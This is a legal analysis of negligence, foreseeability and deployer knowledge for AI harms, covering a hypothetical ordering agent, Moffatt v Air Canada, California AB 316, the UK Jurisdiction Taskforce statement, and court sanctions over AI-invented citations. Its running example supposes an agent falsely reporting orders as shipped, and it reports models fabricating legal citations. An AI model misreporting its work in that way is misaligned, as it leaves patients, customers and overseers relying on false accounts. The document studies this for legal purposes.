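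Suppose a familiar failure causes a bizarre harm. The undelivered part contains a lithium battery, which sits in a hot loading bay for a week, catches fire and burns a passing cyclist. Fire is not one of the risks that make it careless to trust the agent's shipping entries. American lawyers know a similar example in which a cook leaves rat poison beside a stove. The cook is liable if the poison gets into the food, but not if the heat makes it explode and injure a delivery man. The cyclist would probably lose for the same reason.

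A defendant should not escape liability just because a familiar harm came about in a bizarre way. Suppose the clinic's staff believe the new part is on its way and fit an old one in the meantime, and the old part fails because a mouse has chewed through it. The patient still suffers because the clinic had no working part. Leaving aside whether the staff were careless too, the mouse should not excuse the shop, just as the rat did not excuse United Novelty.

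The shop's defence is strongest if the type of failure is new. For example, the agent might ship the part correctly, but the wording of the delivery note might change a setting on the clinic's ventilators through an interaction with their software that no researcher has reported. The patient's lawyer would rely on *Hughes* and argue that AI agents are known to corrupt the records they handle, while the shop would rely on *Doughty* and argue that nobody knew this could happen. The shop has the better argument, unless a check it should have been making anyway would have caught the note, in which case *Jolley* favours the patient.

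A defendant can use the *Doughty* argument for only a short time, because once somebody publishes an account of the interaction, it is a known failure mode for the next business. UK AISI could reasonably describe some of its agents' behaviour in July 2026 as new, but a deployer whose agent did the same thing today would find that much harder to argue.

### How broad a description is too broad?

Several scholars want courts to describe AI risks broadly. Herbosch argues that unpredictability does not bar a negligence claim, because only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, such as harm from a medical system misreading a scan. Gabriel Weil, whose work Abungu summarises, would apply the same idea to proximate cause and hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm.

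Herbosch's argument relies on current systems performing specific tasks. That is true of an agent that processes orders, but less true of one that can browse the web, write software and spend money. Herbosch accepts that the category of harm could become unpredictable as systems grow more autonomous.

Rane goes furthest, arguing that if a model is of a type known to behave unexpectedly, erratic behaviour is itself a foreseeable risk, and its form should not matter.

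One objection is that almost anything looks foreseeable once it has happened. American courts try to judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time, but jurors find this hard. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for precautions against a river flood, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify them. Others were told that the city had taken no precautions and that a flood had followed, and most of them found the city negligent. In research cited in Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox*, people also rated a harm as more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child or a disabled person. A jury might well react the same way to a patient on a ventilator.

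Documents written before the accident help reduce hindsight bias, and there are unusually many of them for AI. An injury in June cannot have influenced a warning in an April system card that the model might falsely report tasks as complete. Some bias remains, because a long system card contains many warnings, and the one that came true will look more prominent after the accident than it did before.

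The other objection is that a sufficiently broad description makes every harm foreseeable, which removes the limit altogether. "AI systems sometimes behave unexpectedly", for example, covers any harm an AI system could do. This is a serious problem for Rane's position but less of one for Herbosch's, since a category such as "misread scans" still excludes many harms. Claimants would still have to prove that the defendant was careless, but a jury cannot decide what precautions were reasonable against a danger as vague as "unexpected behaviour".

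The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed describing a harm in the terms one would use to explain why the conduct was careless. Witt and Savige correctly object that logic doesn't require a court to choose those terms over others, but there is a practical reason to choose them. People take care by adopting precautions, so a description of a risk is useful if the defendant could have used it to identify which precautions to consider.

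| Description of the risk | Was it foreseeable? | What could the shop have done about it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems sometimes behave unexpectedly | Yes, always | Nothing specific, short of not using AI |
| The agent sometimes reports orders as shipped when they are not | Yes, from the system card | Compare its entries with courier receipts |
| A false report could leave a patient without vital equipment | Yes, for a shop that sells such equipment | Have a person confirm those orders first |
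| The agent will misreport this order on Tuesday | No | Nothing, because nobody could know |

The two middle rows are the useful ones, and both favour the patient. They would not help the cyclist, because a sensible person would not compare shipping entries with courier receipts to prevent battery fires.

Courts don't have to reason this way, and judges may well disagree. Matthew van der Merwe and co-authors, whom Abungu cites, think it is unclear how courts will decide whether an injury from AI was unforeseeable. Abungu describes the worry that one judge might readily find an accident foreseeable while another treats the same accident as an outlier.

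Witt and Savige's history suggests that courts could settle this question by convention. Courts never solved the level-of-generality problem in theory, but for accidents that kept recurring they adopted conventions about how broadly to describe the facts, or about whether a type of harm counts as foreseeable. The general descriptions in injury cases and the detailed ones in contract cases are both conventions of this kind. If appellate courts came to treat a false completion report as one recognised kind of risk, a shop could no longer defend itself by pointing to the details of the particular order. Until they do, the result may depend on which judge hears the case and how that judge describes what went wrong.

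## Does it matter that the system acted on its own?

If a shop's AI agent falsely marks a ventilator part as shipped, the shop has two excuses that are easy to confuse. It can say that the agent, not the shop, made the false entry, which we can call the autonomy defence. Or it can say that no reasonable shop would have foreseen the risk, which is the unforeseeability defence.

People confuse the excuse that the system acted on its own with the excuse that the harm was unforeseeable, because when nobody directs an agent step by step, its acts look both like its own and hard to predict. But either excuse can be true without the other. An agent that misreports one order in a thousand does so on its own, and its system card may describe that exact failure. A spreadsheet has no autonomy, but if it fails because of a bug nobody has met before, the failure may be unforeseeable.

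According to *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions*, scholars conventionally argue that it is hard to attribute an autonomous system's acts to its developers or operators. Since the system cannot be liable either, the victim may have nobody to sue. Tribunals and legislators have so far been unreceptive to this autonomy defence, but they have mostly left the unforeseeability defence in place.

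### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced fare after booking. The airline did not allow that and refused the refund, so Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia.

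Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". (The BBC attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's description of the argument.) Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

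Rivers still had to decide whether Air Canada was negligent, because a company can publish a wrong statement without being careless. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. The unforeseeability defence would hardly have helped, since any airline knows that customers rely on what it tells them about fares and that an automated answer can be wrong.

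A small-claims decision from British Columbia does not bind other courts, so *Moffatt* is a good illustration and a weak precedent.

### What California abolished

California has ruled out the autonomy defence in civil actions by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, whatever their level of autonomy. The section applies to both the ventilator shop, which "used" AI, and the agent's developer, but it does not apply in criminal prosecutions.

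Legislators abolished the defence that an AI system acted on its own, though nobody seems to have used it successfully. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no known successful example and cites *Moffatt* as an attempt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) calls the defence theoretical and expresses doubt that it would work. The bill's supporters wanted certainty. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of its two sponsors, told Governor Gavin Newsom in *Request for Signature* (2025) that without the bill, rich technology companies could spend years litigating the undecided point and put pressure on claimants in the meantime.

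Trade groups opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress complained that it listed what defendants could not argue before anyone had worked out when claimants could sue. TechNet feared that the bill would in effect impose strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The privacy committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability. But it also quoted an analysis that gave TechNet some reason to worry. In it, the Assembly's Judiciary Committee wrote that defendants might argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose".

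TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce then made a narrower objection in the Senate. They accepted the bill's aim but thought a court might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system that bore on causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025, and subsection (c) of the final text protects evidence on those three subjects. The Assembly had passed the earlier version by 70 votes to one, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and it accepted the amendments by 78 to none, as LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records. The Children's Advocacy Institute told Newsom that the changes had removed the opposition.

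| What the shop might argue | Position under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agent made the false entry by itself, so the shop is not responsible | Barred |
| Nobody had ever reported an agent doing this | Allowed, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The patient would have suffered the injury even if the part had arrived | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
| The developer concealed the problem | Allowed, as evidence of another's fault |
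| The agent's act was so extraordinary that it broke the link with the shop's carelessness | Unclear |

This history makes it very difficult to argue that AB 316 abolished the unforeseeability defence. An earlier version might have done so, but the legislature changed it. The Institute compared the bill to the rule that a negligent owner of a dangerous dog cannot shift the blame to the dog. In an ordinary negligence claim, though, that owner can still argue that the dog had never shown any sign of biting. California's dog-bite statute removes that defence by making the owner liable even if the dog had always been gentle before, but AB 316 contains no similar provision.

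Subsection (c) is oddly worded. It preserves "any other affirmative defense", which normally means one that the defendant has to prove, and gives evidence on foreseeability as an example. In a negligence case, however, it is mostly the claimant who has to prove that the harm was foreseeable. The section should still protect a defendant who simply denies that the harm was foreseeable, though a claimant might use the wording to argue otherwise. Even before the amendment, the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still bring evidence in reply.

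The last row of the table is harder. Under the most natural reading of the section, the shop may have experts testify that no agent had ever behaved this way, but it may not argue that the agent's own decision relieves the shop of responsibility, as if the agent were a third party. In some trials the same testimony would support both arguments, and the judge would have to tell the jury what it may use the testimony for. No court appears to have applied the section in a published decision during its first eleven months, so this reading is still guesswork.

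The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition in AB 316 "narrow but targeted", and it is certainly narrow. For a shop with a poor record of checking its agent's entries, the law removes an argument that would probably have failed anyway.

### The English statement on autonomous acts

England has no equivalent statute. The nearest thing to an official view is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of 7 July 2026, which six barristers drafted after a public consultation. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs it.

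The statement is not binding, but Burges Salmon notes that judges have cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, and a lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects this one to be "highly influential". Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, said the team had deliberately avoided giving an opinion on what the law should be, according to the Law Gazette. The statement also accepts that English courts do not seem to have applied negligence to AI failures yet. It is best read as an expert forecast of what judges would do.

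The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that the definition covers an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and the user's limited control over the result. The Taskforce nevertheless thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

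Together, the definition and the conclusion limit the defence quite severely. If general unpredictability made an act unforeseeable, every AI system would fall under the exception and the rule would never apply. The defendant therefore has to show that nobody could have foreseen acts of that kind. A shop with a system card that warns of false completion reports could not show that.

The reasoning depends on what lawyers call the chain of causation. A knife manufacturer is not normally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain between the manufacturer and the wound. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the Taskforce saw a policy problem with treating an AI agent's autonomous act the same way, even though it looks rather like an independent decision. A stabbing victim can at least pursue the criminal, but if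 an agent's decision broke the chain, there might be nobody left to answer for the harm.

Freshfields reports the "highly likely" conclusion as part of the discussion of causation. A claimant still has to show that the shop was careless, and elsewhere the Taskforce accepts that a loss generally stays with the victim if nobody was at fault. But according to the Taskforce, a careless shop cannot escape liability merely because the agent took the last step. Lavy acknowledged a possible "liability gap" where a business deploys AI reasonably and it still causes harm.

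Some defendants cannot use either excuse. An NHS trust owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which it cannot discharge by handing the work to somebody else. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks a trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

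For everyone else, much depends on the system's capabilities and limitations, how autonomous it is, and how closely people supervised it or should have done. Pinsent Masons reads the statement to mean that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. But A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce also expects courts to have difficulty holding AI providers liable for more autonomous systems unless the law develops. Both could be right, because a reasonable business would supervise a less predictable agent more closely, but a claimant would also find it harder to show that anyone should have expected what happened.

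The shop is more exposed to liability than the company that trained the underlying model. The Taskforce thinks a careless user or the developer of a narrowly targeted application is more likely to be liable than the maker of a general-purpose model that somebody put to an unforeseeable use. It also thinks that creating a "source of danger" or issuing safety updates can weaken a developer's position. A&O Shearman calls the businesses between the model's maker and the customer a "squeezed middle" because they may be liable for losses they cannot recover from their suppliers.

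An English court would probably decide Moffatt's claim the same way. The Taskforce expects judges to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. Judges are less likely to do so if the company clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says that nobody reviews it. Enyo Law cautions that no English court has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement on somebody's behalf.

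### The black-box argument

The Californian and English approaches both leave the unforeseeability defence in place. In 1996, the lawyer Curtis Karnow made an early version of an argument that would make this defence very powerful. Karnow expected networks of intelligent programs to interact so unpredictably that courts could no longer apply proximate cause to them, and proposed an insurance scheme instead.

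Legal scholars now usually cite the version of this argument in Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). As Abungu summarises it, Bathaee argues that AI models find patterns in more data than anyone could read, reach solutions that no person would think of, and rely on relationships among so many variables that nobody can picture them. Even the people who built a model may therefore be unable to foresee what it will do, so it seems absurd to expect a reasonable person to foresee it.

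Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland extend the argument to breach. If nobody can list the ways a system might cause harm, developers can't know which tests or precautions would be enough, so a diligent developer may not be negligent when the system acts in a way nobody foresaw. They add that even if a person mishandled the system, its unforeseeable act will often break the causal link between that mistake and the injury.

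A kind of harm can be foreseeable even when nobody can explain or predict the particular output that causes it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they knew that it could make the stomach bleed. Testers can likewise measure how often an agent falsely reports success without knowing what happened inside the model. Opacity does make it harder for the patient to prove why an order went wrong, which is a problem of factual cause. The Taskforce suggests that judges could ease this problem by drawing inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records.

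Bathaee's argument still applies to types of failure that nobody has observed. That category was much larger in 2018, when few AI agents were in use and little testing had been published.

### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu rejects the black-box argument for a different reason, arguing that developers chose to make their systems opaque. The idea comes from Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar, who write about "abstraction", the engineer's practice of defining a device by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. Designers decide what to leave out, and that decision affects who seems responsible when something goes wrong.

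On this view, a developer that builds a large neural network has chosen accuracy over being able to explain the result. Simpler methods, such as decision trees and fixed rules, are easier to follow but perform worse. Developers also choose autonomy when they use reinforcement learning, and they give up the ability to say how the model will handle each situation. Abungu thinks it unfair for developers to profit from these trade-offs and then use the resulting unpredictability as an excuse.

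One of the three objections Abungu answers is that unpredictability is inherent in the technology, because large models develop behaviour that nobody designed and engineers can only know so much in advance. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete, since developers could still do more to reduce the problem, and ignoring a known risk is a choice. But this answer needs to go further, because for much of what agents do, the only transparent alternative is to have no agent. A decision tree, for example, cannot read a customer's email, find the right part and book a courier. The choice developers made was therefore often to build an agent at all.

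Another objection is that AI companies spend heavily on interpretability, the study of what happens inside their models. Abungu replies that the companies put performance first and did this work afterwards, as a repair. The remaining objection is that building systems this way must be reasonable because the whole industry does it. Abungu has strong legal support against this objection, because American courts have often held that a common industry practice can still be careless.

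Abungu's proposal for the courts is more modest than the argument might suggest. It concerns only personal injuries, only agents that work with little or no human oversight, and only claims against developers. It has three parts:

- Courts should keep the existing rules on foreseeability wherever these already let injured people bring their claims.
- Judges deciding duty should treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as foreseeable.
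- Juries should continue to decide breach and proximate cause on the detailed facts, so that a developer can still show that it took care or that the harm was a freak.

Abungu's scheme would let more cases reach a jury without deciding their outcome. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from duty because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. The scheme largely meets this objection, since the developer can still make that point to the jury.

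Abungu also relies on cases in which American courts shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct had left the claimant without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, so nobody could say how it happened, and the California Supreme Court placed the burden on the motel. The parallel is attractive but imperfect, because *Haft* was about proving what caused the deaths, and nobody doubted that people can drown in an unguarded pool.

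### A deployer that designed nothing

Abungu's argument, as it stands, does not apply to the ventilator shop, because the shop did not choose a neural network over a decision tree and could not have made the agent more transparent. Abungu's rule on duty would make little difference to the shop anyway, since a business that accepts an order for a patient's breathing equipment will rarely persuade a judge that it owed the patient no duty of care.

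A similar argument does apply to a deployer's own choices. The shop chose an agent over ordinary order software with fixed rules. It decided which orders the agent could close without human review, what other systems the agent could reach, and whether to keep a log. Each decision could sacrifice some predictability for speed or lower wages, the kind of trade-off Abungu criticises in developers. A deployer that retrains the model on its own data goes further, and Abungu accepts that a jury might absolve the original developer if the customer had changed the model enough.

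Other deployers have made hardly any choices. Suppose a clinic has used the same ordering software for ten years, and the supplier adds an agent in a routine update without mentioning it. In California, AB 316 would still stop the clinic from blaming the agent, because the clinic "used" AI whether or not it realised this. But the clinic would have a good argument that it could not have foreseen a kind of failure its old software never had, at least until it was told about the change or should have noticed it.

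When a failure is documented, the patient can rely on the system card, which is better evidence of what the shop could have foreseen than any theory about how the developer might have built the model. The patient needs Abungu's argument only for undocumented failures, and there the shop has a better excuse than the developer. But the shop could still have had a person confirm every order that a patient's life depended on, and it could have seen why that was sensible without knowing how the agent might fail.

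## What is a deployer taken to know?

Suppose the manager who bought the agent read only the sales page, and nobody at the shop opened the system card, where the developer had published its warning about false completion reports. After the patient's injury, the shop can truthfully say that it did not know about the problem. This rarely defeats a negligence claim, because courts consider constructive knowledge as well as actual knowledge. Actual knowledge is what someone in the business knew, and constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing because a reasonable person in the same position would have found it out.

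A company has actual knowledge through its staff. If a warehouse worker notices that orders marked "shipped" are still on the shelf, and reporting such errors is part of the job, a court will usually treat the company as knowing about them too, even if the owner never heard about them.

Constructive knowledge depends on what a sensible business of the same kind would have looked for. A business that lets software fill orders for breathing equipment should read the documents that come with the software, but need not follow machine learning conferences. A business that guessed what those documents contained and avoided reading them for that reason is in a weaker legal position, because criminal courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

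### What experts must know

The law can require more care from people who know more. Under section 12 of the Third Restatement of Torts, a jury deciding whether a defendant took reasonable care can consider the defendant's above-average skill or knowledge. In the English case *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a factory worker had died of cancer after years of contact with mineral oil. The judge held that an employer must keep reasonably up to date as knowledge of a danger develops, and that an employer who knows more than most may have to take more than the usual precautions.

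English courts compare a professional with other members of the same profession. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a professional who uses an AI system without checking that it suits the task is likely to be in breach of duty, particularly if the product is new or the provider untested. The Taskforce also thinks that anyone who uses AI to provide services to others should understand it sufficiently. Mishcon de Reya expects guidance from professional bodies, such as the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, to influence what the courts require. A professional body can therefore add to what all its members are taken to know by publishing guidance.

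The shop is an expert in medical supplies but not in AI. A court would expect it to know what can happen to a patient whose ventilator part does not arrive, and to take notice of warnings written for customers. It would not expect the shop to discover a new form of prompt injection. The developer may know little about ventilators, but a court would expect it to know what other AI specialists know, including what its competitors have published. The Taskforce says the developer of a specialised tool may owe a duty of care if it "knew, or should have known" that the output was likely to contain harmful errors that users would find hard to detect.

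### The invisible cracks

Courts judge a defendant's knowledge as it stood at the time of the act. The classic English example is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Two men were paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at a Chesterfield hospital on 13 October 1947. Their spinal anaesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules, which the hospital kept in phenol, a disinfectant, so that the needle would not pick up germs from the glass. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped into the ampoules through cracks too fine to see.

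The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew of the general danger that an ampoule could crack and that phenol in the spine would be disastrous, so he inspected every ampoule before using it. He did not know that a crack could escape inspection. A textbook first drew the British profession's attention to this in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the court held that a competent anaesthetist would not have known of the risk in 1947. The two men lost.

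The claimants mainly argued that the phenol should have been dyed so deeply that any leak would show. Some hospitals did this, and American publications had mentioned colouring. Graham had never heard of using dye in this way, and the only British paper anyone could trace on storing ampoules in disinfectant did not mention deep dye. The court did not blame him, although the precaution would have required only what Lord Justice Somervell called "the speaking of a sentence". The law cannot demand even a very easy precaution from a person who has no reason to think of it. Foreign publications are much easier to find now than in 1947, so a court might expect more of a modern specialist, though probably not of a shopkeeper.

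Suppose the shop's manager reads the agent's log every evening. A false "shipped" entry looks exactly like a true one, so this check is no more useful than Graham's inspection. If nobody had ever reported false entries, *Roe* would help the shop considerably. But once the public system card has reported them, the shop looks more like a hospital still using the old method in 1952.

### After a warning

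Denning also said that hospitals that continued the 1947 practice after the textbook's warning "could not complain if they were found guilty of negligence".

The shop's position can change just as quickly. Suppose it installs the agent in March, before anyone has reported the problem. The developer publishes the system card in April, and on 1 June a clinic phones to say that an order marked "shipped" never arrived. *Roe* protects the shop for orders it handled in March. The shop has constructive knowledge once a reasonable customer would have read the card, soon after it appears, and actual knowledge from 1 June. The law gives a defendant reasonable time to respond, but that may be only a few hours for orders on which a patient's life depends, because staff can start confirming those by hand the same day.

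The clinic's call establishes what the shop knew. Whether it was careless to keep the agent running also depends on what precautions were available and which ones the shop took. Denning could be so definite because the hospitals had an easy way to avoid the danger.

A deployer that ignores a warning can also recover less from its supplier. If the shop sues the developer over its own losses, the court may reduce the damages because the shop was partly at fault. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce thinks such a reduction is most likely in commercial cases, for example where a user ignores the warnings supplied with a system or fails to step in when errors first appear.

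### Lawyers who cited invented cases

The best evidence of how courts treat a known AI failure comes from cases in which lawyers filed citations fabricated by AI. Judges can check for themselves whether a cited case exists, so they spend little time on proof and much more on the lawyers' excuses.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief that cited six court opinions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases, which was believable in early 2023, a few months after its release. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026), the lawyers were penalised because they had consciously avoided finding out the truth and had vouched for the cases after the court questioned them, not simply because they had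 used ChatGPT.

Not knowing that an AI system could invent citations was still an effective excuse in *United States v. Cohen* (2024). Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, had given his own lawyer false citations from Google Bard, which Cohen thought was a kind of search engine. The judge found no bad faith and imposed no sanctions.

According to Restrepo and colleagues, guidance from professional bodies since 2024 has considerably weakened the excuse of not knowing. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 and similar documents in Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina tell lawyers to understand what generative AI can and cannot do before they use it for clients. A lawyer who has not heard of invented citations has therefore not kept up with professional guidance.

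The High Court in London reached much the same position in June 2025 in *Ayinde v Haringey*, which dealt with two cases. In one, a barrister for a man seeking housing cited five cases that did not exist and denied using AI to find them. In the other, a solicitor relied on legal research that the client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators and said that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources. They also said that guidance alone was not enough. Heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps, and in future cases the court would ask whether they had done so. That November, an immigration tribunal referred another lawyer to a regulator over one invented case and four misrepresented ones, according to Charlotin's database.

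By 2026, American appeal courts were hearing more sophisticated excuses. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes three of the rulings:

- In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.
- In *Farris* (April), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product from the legal publisher Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit said the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".
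- In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It too said that prompt disclosure and an apology might have earned a lesser sanction.

The Sixth Circuit had good reason to distrust a well-known brand. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, even though they look up real documents before answering.

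Some excuses still help. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a court that spared a law firm with an AI policy and more than 200 trained employees, but ordered one of its lawyers to pay $2,500 personally. That lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, learned that quotations in a filing did not exist, then removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal court called a similar correction a coverup. The $110,204.38 in that case is the largest sum involving a lawyer among the American entries that Vaquill AI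 examined.

Most of the lawyers treated leniently in 2026 had taken precautions or were candid afterwards. No court in these cases accepted that a lawyer could reasonably be unaware of the problem.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. Willison (2025) counted 116 cases there in May 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November 2026, about twenty times as many.

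New cases are becoming less common. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, but only 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, though some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet.

The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Most of the American entries involve people who represented themselves, and courts often gave a warning instead of a penalty. When Vaquill AI analysed the data in October 2026, it found 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. The entries involving lawyers rose from four for 2023 to 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for roughly the first nine months of 2026. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors, so the database cannot be used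 to calculate a failure rate. Charlotin does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

The fall does not make ignorance a better excuse, because after more than 2,000 published decisions, the profession knows that AI systems invent citations.

### How far this applies outside the legal profession

The rulings are good evidence of what a defendant is taken to know, but weaker evidence of whether it is liable. They suggest that a defendant can plead ignorance of a new AI failure for a year or two at most, if the failure makes the news and professional bodies issue guidance. A court might give a medical supplies shop longer, because it has no bar association to warn it.

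A lawyer's duty is also unusually strict. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. A lawyer can check that a case exists in a few minutes, but a shop that checked every step of its agent's work as thoroughly would have little reason to use an agent.

Courts can impose sanctions without finding that anyone was injured, so these cases offer almost no guidance on causation or remoteness. Restrepo and colleagues point out that a client must prove breach, causation and damage to win a malpractice claim. Some clients could prove all three. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, and a client whose case ends because of a lawyer's false citations may well have a loss to sue over.

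Sanctions can be harder to obtain than damages, because some kinds require bad faith. The judge in *Cohen* thought Cohen's lawyer had certainly been negligent, which would have satisfied the fault requirement in a negligence claim but was not enough for sanctions. Under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, breaking a rule does not by itself give anyone a claim against a lawyer, but it may be evidence that the lawyer failed to meet the standard of care.

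Restrepo and colleagues also argue, more boldly, that fabrication is foreseeable because it is partly deterministic. They model a chatbot as a single simplified component and give it a case based on *Mata*. It produces six correct pieces of legal analysis and then switches to an invented case at a point they can calculate. This is a toy model with numbers they chose themselves, so it cannot predict when a real system will fail, but the law does not need such a prediction. Their practical advice is better than the physics, because a reader who checks the first few paragraphs and finds them accurate may relax just before the error. A shop that checked only the agent's first week of orders could make the same mistake.

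### Statutes that create knowledge

A statute can give a deployer knowledge of a system's risks by requiring another company to describe them in writing and the deployer to act on that description. The EU AI Act of 2024 does this for high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Article 9 requires the provider, roughly the developer, to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to such risks.

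Article 26 requires a deployer to use the system according to the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that following the instructions may still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must promptly inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. These duties make it hard for a deployer to claim ignorance, because it must read the instructions to follow them, and monitoring gives it actual knowledge of its own system's failures. Some companies may be tempted to monitor less closely to avoid acquiring that knowledge.

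No deployer has to comply with Article 26 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the EU institutions agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Even then it would probably not cover the ventilator shop, because ordinary order processing is not on the list. It would cover a hospital that used AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

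The Act does not specify when a breach entitles a victim to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to address this. It would have allowed courts to presume, in some circumstances, that a deployer's failure to follow the instructions caused what the system did. As Mishcon de Reya notes, the EU has dropped the proposal, so a victim's right to compensation depends on each member state's law.

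Colorado has retreated further. Its 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new statute, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the general duty of care and focuses on notices, explanations and human review for people affected by important automated decisions. Developers will still have to tell deployers about a system's known limitations, so deployers may learn of limitations that the statute does not require them to act on.

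### When breaking a statute is evidence of negligence

In many American states, breaking a safety statute is negligence in itself unless the defendant has a good excuse. In California, it creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut, and in some other states it is only evidence for the jury to weigh. In England, a victim can sue directly for breach of a statutory duty only if Parliament intended to allow such claims, but the breach may still be evidence of negligence.

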